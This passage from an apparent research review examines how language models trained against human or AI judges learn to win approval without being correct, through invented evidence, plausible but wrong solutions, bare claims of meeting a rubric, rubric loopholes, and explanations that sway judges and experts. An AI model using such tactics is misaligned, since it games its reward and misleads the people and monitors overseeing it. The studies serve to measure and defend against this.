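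The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses before hacking began. A ratio near 1 means the feature was about equally common in both. Self-praise was at first more common in unsuccessful responses, so learning the task made it less frequent, and the model took far longer to exploit it. There were only six runs, but the order is the same within both datasets.

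Another judge may miss the damage to instruction-following. The model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, a stricter test of instruction-following, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising model scored higher than the model trained without the bonus, 10.5 to 8.5.

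### People who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show this clearly with human evaluators, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. Wen and colleagues separately measured whether an output was correct, whether a person approved it, and how it scored under the training reward.

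In one task, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a model of people's verdicts on such arguments or from a model of general preferences between chatbot responses. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 per problem on average. The easy tests stood in for human judgement because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

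The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced each output.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
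|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators' greater readiness to accept answers can't explain the 58.5% error rate. About half of the answers were right, so someone who accepted everything would be wrong about half the time. The evaluators did worse than that, so they must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

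The evaluators made at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or quoted selectively was more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they failed most of the official ones.

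As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with correctness itself as the reward and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imitation rewards. On the reading task, the training did not reward the model for improving its arguments. These were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

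So rewarding a model for being believed made judges believe it more often without making its answers more accurate, while rewarding it for being correct improved accuracy but only slightly increased how often judges believed it. A correct answer is of limited use to a judge who can't recognise it, so some reward for being understood seems necessary. This is part of the appeal of effect labels.

### Was the right answer ever available?

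Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models never received the passage, and the model being trained received only its opening. A check with GPT-4o suggested that in 86–88% of cases the opening didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. In terms of the decomposition, r_true was almost impossible to raise, which left B as the only term to increase.

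They reran the training with general preferences as the reward, used a newer model, and gave the whole passage to both that model and the reward model. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced the missing information problem but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They don't count this as hacking because accuracy didn't fall, though a rising reward with flat accuracy would meet the condition that Wang, Hao and colleagues use.

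The critique doesn't invalidate the human measurements, since the evaluators had the passage and still accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training would produce an effect this large. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the other reading setting or the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

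A mathematics experiment avoids this problem because the models had all the information they needed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A judge saw each problem and solution but not the reference answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was correct. This table shows results on held-out problems over 150 training steps, with judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

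| Model in training | Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Across these and six other pairings, average accuracy never rose by more than four points at any stage. When Wang used correctness as the reward with the same settings, the larger model gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with that reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

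The hacked answers mostly look like honest work. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Better judges were fooled less, but even the 7B judge accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers after the model trained against it, up from 16% before. A judge's accuracy before training therefore helps predict how well it will hold up compared with other judges, but overstates how reliable it will be once a model has trained against it.

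### Rubrics under pressure

A rubric splits the judge's verdict into separate checks, which should make it harder for a response to score well on general appeal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested how well this works on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

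Their main measure covers the criteria the model has just learned to get credit for. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The weak judge gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, for claims the response only implied, and for being on roughly the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

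A strong judge doesn't help if the rubric is the problem. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the response of the model given medical training with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without the rubrics rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so the trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

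No human verdict settles which of these two preferences was right, and the panel could have its own biases. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a specific reason for caution about using other models as referees. It compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. The models trained against reasoning judges scored highly with the stronger judge used as the gold standard, but they did so by learning to produce outputs that also deceived other judges, including the one behind Arena-Hard.

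A model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to claim that it has satisfied the rubric instead of doing so. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this in a model that first imitated answers from a teacher that had seen the rubrics, then trained on rubric scores for science questions. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or claiming to be correct. When asked to derive a formula, the model gave no formulas but claimed to have provided a complete derivation that met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. Another model's response, which did contain formulas, scored 0.648.

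The researchers told the same judge to regrade the flagged responses and give no credit for such claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of the original score had come from those claims. The other model had learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the drafts it wrote itself, instead of copying finished answers. Only 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The first model may have picked up the habit from its teacher, which had been told to maximise the rubric score.

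### Loopholes in generated rubrics

If another model writes the rubric, it can contain a loophole before training starts. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give a definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents contain no prevention trials and no such probability. On one criterion, a generated rubric gave full credit for concluding from the absence of trials that the probability was zero. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one explaining that the documents couldn't support a probability scored 36.

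For each task, one model writes a rubric from the question and evidence. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes the highest-scoring answer it can. A judge scores the attacker's answer against a prepared honest answer, and a verifier then checks the attacker's answer against a certificate listing which claims the evidence permits. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

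Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, it exploited between 36% and 98%, but it never exploited rubrics based on the certificates. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested, but the attacker still exploited the best model's rubrics on 22% of the difficult tasks.

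The exact rates are uncertain. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, changing only the verifying model moved one result from 33% to 76%. The experiment also involves no training, and a capable attacker that reads the rubric may find loopholes that a model in training would never come across.

### Can anyone predict which loophole a model will find?

For simple exploits, the answer seems to be yes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reason that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. With N responses per training step, they define

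exposure = N × (share of responses that contain the exploit) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, and they measured both shares before training started. They studied 14 kinds of response that contain no mathematical work, from meaningless symbols to bare claims of being correct. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges.

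The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The exploit that took hold first was the one with the highest exposure, meaning the most common in the model's output, in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers paired a more common exploit with one that the judge accepted more readily, and the more common one won every time. In one pair it won with an acceptance rate of 61% against 90% for the other exploit, and in another with 69% against 86%. Auditing the judge alone therefore isn't enough, because the risk also depends on what the model already tends to write.

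All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the model initially solved about 17% of the time. When the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This value is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, so an accepted exploit counts more than twice as much when real success is rare.

These predictions are narrow. Exposure predicts the first exploit, but a different one sometimes took over later in the run. The original model almost never produced any of the 14 kinds (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data. Without this addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The method also needs a list of exploits in advance, and a fluent solution with one wrong sum is much harder to list than an empty response.

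Monitoring during training can still help when prediction fails. In CHERRL, an agent that compared early and late responses located the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a model's probabilities for a response change when the model is given the rubric. This measure requires no judge, yet it closely followed the panel's scores and showed when training against the weak judge had stopped helping.

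### Any approval, or movement toward the label?

These experiments rewarded the model for winning the judge's approval, whether or not its answer was right. C2 and the hints for image questions instead reward the helper for moving the judge toward a known label. The control by Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, whatever the evaluator believed. If the label is right, these three reward rules treat the possible outcomes as follows.

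| Outcome | Reward for approval | Reward for correctness | Reward for moving toward the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge moves toward a right answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge moves away from a right answer | No | Yes | Penalty |
| Judge moves toward a wrong answer | Yes | No | Penalty |
| Judge moves away from a wrong answer | No | No | Yes |

Only the last rule penalizes a helper for convincing the judge of something false. This gives the helper an incentive to find out which answer is right, which a reward for approval never does. That is an advantage of effect labels, and it means the failures in this section don't necessarily apply to C2.

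However, the rule penalises persuasion only when it supports a wrong answer. To move the judge toward the label, the helper must be able to pick the right side and get the judge to agree. If the helper usually picks correctly, anything that makes the judge more compliant will also raise its reward.

Suppose a helper picks the right one of two answers on 90% of training questions, and its text always moves an undecided judge to a probability of 0.85 for its choice. As in the earlier random-advocate example, the judge's log-probability for the right answer rises by 0.53 when the helper is right and falls by 1.20 when it is wrong. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.53 − 0.1 × 1.20 = +0.36, so training reinforces both the choices and the persuasion. In use, the same helper may be given questions where the wrong answer is better presented, and it may be right on only 40% of them. Its average effect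 is then 0.4 × 0.53 − 0.6 × 1.20 = −0.51. The helper is still as persuasive as it was in training, but no label now penalises it for arguing for the wrong answer.

A proper score rewards the helper for arguing less forcefully where it is often wrong, but the helper can learn this only from the kinds of question it trains on. C2's misleading examples and its judge's training in rejecting rubrics also limit the problem. Google DeepMind's debate training instead adds a second model that argues the other side. In all of these methods, errors that the helper and judge share are the hardest to remove, because nothing leads the helper to argue less forcefully or the judge to disagree.

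## Do explanations make judges more accurate or only more willing to agree?

A helper can lead judges to wrong verdicts even when nobody has trained it to win their approval. Cai and colleagues measured this with JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), a benchmark that changes only the explanation shown with each answer.

The benchmark has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to misread. GPT-5.4 mini answered each of the 180 questions in the main set, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen image-reading models then rated every answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They had the image but no reference answer. The top two ratings count as acceptance.

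Each answer appeared alone and with several kinds of text. A *plain justification* explains why the answer is right. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning the model wrote while producing the answer. The persuasive versions rewrite that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, ranging from compliments to threats. As controls, Cai and colleagues used reasoning from a different question and filler that describes careful analysis without naming anything in the image.

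The table shows averages over the 14 judges. The accuracy column follows from the two acceptance rates and the mix of right and wrong answers.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | 58% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% | 57% |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 88.3% | 56% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 70.1% | 87.4% | 57% |
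| Empty filler | 54.5% | 74.9% | 59% |
| Reasoning from another question | 25.5% | 46.0% | 61% |

All three kinds of supporting explanation made judges accept more answers, both right ones (by about 11 points) and wrong ones (by about 13). The decision criterion, c, fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, a clear shift toward acceptance. Discriminability, d', rose by 0.04 to 0.09, but the confidence intervals include zero, and about as many judges got worse as improved. Labelling one of these explanations by its effect on the verdict would therefore mostly record which answer the explanation happened to support.

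The result for d' is too imprecise to show that explanations had no effect. The average rates in the table correspond to a d' of only about 0.54 without help, and the confidence interval for the effect of plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Explanations could have improved these judges' discrimination by almost half, or reduced it by almost a third, without the experiment detecting it.

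Overall accuracy falls by less than two points, so it barely reflects the shift. Judges that saw an explanation of the wrong picture were even more accurate than judges that saw no explanation, because they rejected more answers, both right and wrong, and slightly more than half of the answers were wrong. As in the earlier invented example, the result depends on the proportion of right answers. If 80% were right, plain justifications would appear to raise accuracy from 70% to 76%.

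Using the judge's acceptance rate as a benchmark score shows the damage more clearly. GPT-5.4 mini answered 47% of the main set correctly. The average judge would score it at 67% from its answers alone, and at 78% from the same answers with plain justifications.

Judges reversed even some confident verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with empty filler.

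### Does an explanation have to sound persuasive?

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain justification. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each text contained. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with how many additional wrong answers judges accepted. The models rated threats highest and dense presentation of information lowest, but the two raised acceptance by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points.

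The rewrites had to keep the original reasoning, so the experiment can't show how well rhetoric works without that reasoning. Rhetoric added nothing to an explanation that already gave reasons specific to the question. A developer who screened help for flattery and pressure would remove texts like the praise for Answer A's "care and clarity" in the opening example, but would let through calm explanations of wrong answers.

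In the controls, empty filler made judges slightly stricter, so extra text alone does not produce the effect. Borrowed reasoning made them much stricter, raising the share of right answers they rejected from 23% to 54%. The judges were evidently reading the explanations and, to some extent, grading them instead of the answers.

Pointing to part of an image can also make judges more likely to accept wrong answers. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 57.5% of those with only a written justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box showed the object's location correctly, but it would have been there whether or not the answer was right. The image hints that Hou and colleagues tested also directed attention to parts of a picture,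 but unlike a box around one candidate, each had to include something that helped the model choose between two plausible alternatives.

Being able to answer a question only partly protects a judge from a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by about six percentage points.

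### Two exceptional judges and some weak remedies

Models varied widely in how easily explanations swayed them. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, rejected 41.7% of wrong answers without explanations but only 10.4% with plain justifications. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject wrong answers when they saw explanations.

The content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its criterion moved slightly toward rejection, by 0.11 or 0.12, for all three kinds of supporting explanation and for empty filler. GPT-5.6 Luna did become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d' rose by 0.50 with plain justifications but also by 0.29 with filler, so more than half of the gain may not have come from the reasons given. On the set of photographs, explanations made Luna more likely to accept answers, as they did other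 judges.

Each commercial judge ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro and "minimal" or none for the others. That difference may have contributed to Pro's resistance. But more reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, because explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when judges were asked to reason before giving a verdict.

Cai and colleagues also tried adding a single sentence to the instructions of ten judges. The two most effective sentences told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, or to work out its own answer before checking the candidate. They increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13% respectively, in relative terms, compared with giving the judge explanations without a warning. The effect depended heavily on the model, as the conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by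 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0. An instruction to be strict can make the judge less willing to accept answers, but it gives the judge no new way to tell which explanations are wrong. Working out an answer first at least gives the judge something to compare with the explanation.

### What happens when people receive explanations?

Experiments on people found a similar pattern several years earlier. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but explaining it did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

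In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people who fact-checked claims with a language model's explanation worked faster than people who used search results, and were about as accurate overall. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reported a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations could make them less likely to accept wrong advice, depending on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain by checking.

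More recent experiments in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) produced results of both kinds. In one, university students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing. In another, they answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each participant had ten questions, and the AI's answer was right on six. One group of 20 saw a language model's written explanation with each of the AI's answers, and another saw the probability that the AI gave to every option.

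| Task and help | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

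On the puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected the AI's mistakes, meaning they chose the right answer, less than half as often as people who saw probabilities. The puzzles had eight options, so someone could reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one. We therefore can't convert the 16.2% directly into a rate of false acceptance.

In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues presented this as a strong effect, with p < .001 for the difference in correction rates across conditions. The test statistic for that difference matches the one for overall accuracy to two decimal places, so they may have reported the accuracy test twice. In a revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = .055), and they describe it only as a pattern in their sample.

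The counts are small. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, the two rates are 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. All participants saw the same few puzzles, and several answers from one person are not independent evidence. An effect of this size is plausible given the other studies, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

In a smaller puzzle experiment, 27 students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their minds at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about level after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation. The explanations were a mixture of written ones and heatmaps that highlighted parts of the puzzle.

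In the LSAT results, by contrast, explanations made people more likely both to accept right advice and to correct wrong advice. People who saw explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone, and a greater readiness to agree can't produce that result. The first version also duplicates statistics here, so it is uncertain how much explanations improved the correction of wrong advice, but the gain in accuracy is large.

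Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also verbal, whereas a puzzle-solver has to translate the words back into shapes. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. For example, on the LSAT the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which made the probabilities poor guidance, while on the puzzles it spread them over several options.

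### Does research protect people from wrong answers?

People outside a laboratory can usually look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether doing so helps people oversee an AI system that knows more than they do. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants gave their initial probabilities, read a long answer from GPT-4, researched the question online and gave their final probabilities. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, chosen so that the answers would help show whether GPT-4's argument was accurate.

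The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This may be confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who starts with a fluent argument for one side may search for the facts it mentions, find that many are real, and treat this as support for the conclusion.

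Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people who conversed with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The results give reason to doubt that the conversations helped people spot the model's errors. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they exchanged no messages at all.

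People may have achieved much of the gain with a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. A person who knows the answers to 40% of two-option questions and guesses on the rest would get 70% right. If the model is right on 75% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, the strategy would raise this to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%. That is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. The pattern in the conversations doesn't prove that people did this, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from a second task, where participants answered questions about long stories they had too little time to read, so prior knowledge would have been of little use.

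In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely about similar problems, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for each of the two options. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people could have matched that score by accepting its answers. Those who didn't see the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who saw them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's result.

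These experiments used models now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their mistakes are probably harder for a non-expert to find.

### Experts and an agent with a randomly assigned opinion

Unlike the freelancers, the 50 participants in Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, were specialists. They practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

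The participants had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

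The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. The agent's preference also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, but in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

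The trial had no right option, so it measures influence rather than error, which makes it an unusually pure test of readiness to agree. If a dataset had marked one option as correct, the coin flip that set the agent's preference would also have decided whether its arguments were labelled "helpful" or "misleading". An honest case for either option can contain real information about its merits, but the agent's preference contained none.

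People's own accounts were a poor guide to the agent's influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says that people usually assume the agent does the calculations in such work while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

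The trial doesn't show whether the arguments persuaded the experts or the experts agreed to save effort. Both options were defensible and the experts had about an hour for the task, so they had little reason to argue. Cornelißen also reports that the analysis plan was registered only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect this large is still unlikely to depend on choices made in the analysis.

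### When can a judge check an explanation?

The strongest argument for explanations is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Tracing a proposed route through a maze is much faster than discovering it, and a wrong route runs into a wall. In the arithmetic question from the opening section, a judge that has overlooked 2 × 7 can, once shown it, quickly confirm that it gives 14 and that 2 and 7 have no common factor.

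The reasoning about effort in the maze experiments can be written as a formula. Suppose a judge receives advice on a choice between two answers, and the advice is right with probability p. A check costs k. It exposes a share q of the wrong advice, but also leads the judge to reject a share f of the right advice. If an error costs L, accepting the advice at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Checking it first costs k + (1 − p)(1 − q)L + pfL. The check is therefore worth making if

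k < L[(1 − p)q − pf]

An explanation can help by making advice quicker to check (lowering k) or by making the check better at telling wrong advice from right (raising q). Lowering k is useless if q stays near zero, because a quick check that wrong advice passes as easily as right advice makes the judge more confident but no more accurate. Reading an explanation to see whether it sounds coherent is one such check.

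The formula also shows why people stop checking good advisers. Suppose a check exposes 80% of wrong advice and wrongly rejects 2% of right advice. If the advice is right 60% of the time, the check is worth up to 0.31L. At 90% it is worth only 0.06L, and at 98% it would do more harm than good even if it took no time or effort. Deferring to a very reliable AI system is then sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but someone whose job is to find that system's remaining errors can't find them by deferring to it.

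The maze experiments are the most direct evidence for the condition, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort required. The LSAT results also fit, since readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with a short passage they already have, and explanations there helped people find errors as well as accept right answers. The visual puzzles fit as a contrasting case, because a reader has to rebuild the pattern from the description, which may be nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues did not vary the ease of checking separately, so the comparison between these two tasks supports the condition but does not test it.

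The fact-checking experiment suggests one way the condition can fail. An explanation that adds facts gives readers more claims to look up, and readers who trust it save time by not looking them up. Search results take longer to read but provide evidence from outside the model. The freelancers in the oversight study had outside evidence, but they may have lacked the training to see where a legal or surgical argument went wrong.

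How easy a check is therefore depends on who is checking. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent on the same data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so differences in skill may explain part of the pattern.

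Judges who can check an answer also don't always do so. The judges in JUPE could answer almost all of the 70 easy questions and always had the image available, so checking took little effort. Explanations still made most of them accept more wrong answers. They weren't told to solve the question first, and nothing rewarded them for the effort.

Training a model can make its errors harder to catch, even for a judge who checks its work. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, testing a program was about as easy for the students after the model's training as before, but it exposed fewer of the errors.

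## Is it easier to persuade people of what is true?

Judges who can't catch an error by checking might still have some protection if errors are harder to argue for. Persuasion researchers call this a *truth advantage*, meaning that people accept arguments for true claims more often than for false ones when the persuader tries equally hard at both.

The size of the advantage determines what a developer gets by selecting for persuasion. Suppose helpers argue for right and wrong answers equally often, and convince the judge with probability a when the answer is right and b when it is wrong. Then

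share of successful arguments that support a right answer = a / (a + b)

If a is 80% and b is 20%, the share is 80%. A developer who kept whatever convinced the judge would then mostly keep support for right answers, without using any labels. If a and b are equal, the share is 50%, the same as before the selection.

A truth advantage would also make effect labels safer. A helper that usually picks the right side in training but often picks the wrong one later would do much less damage if most of its arguments for wrong answers failed.

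### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues looked for a truth advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence for its side.

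| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When these models were allowed to invent evidence, they moved people about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from one. For the two versions of GPT-4o, the confidence intervals allow a truth advantage of at most about 1 and 3.6 points, which is small compared with effects of 12 or 13 points. The newer models' effects differed more between the two directions, but did not consistently favour the truth. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

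In the experiment with the model without safeguards, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). Participants had picked theories they half believed, so a model arguing for a theory was partly agreeing with them.

Some differences did favour the truth. In the same experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. An effect label records only the direction of a shift, so it would not show this difference.

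False beliefs were also easy to reverse. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. With the unsafeguarded model, such corrections lowered average belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Before the correction, participants read that the AI had probably misled them, which may explain part of the drop. In the last experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also got a correction, which did not weaken the effect of those arguments.

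People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants were asked to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion who would share a supportive post by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that proportion by no more than 9 points with any model. A judge may therefore show a larger truth advantage when its reputation depends on the verdict.

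The gap between arguing for and against conspiracy theories was largest when the model was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With standard GPT-4o, this instruction lowered the share of false claims in arguments for the theories from 23% to 6%, and those arguments lost about two-thirds of their effect. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often starting with accurate facts and ending up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, the effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

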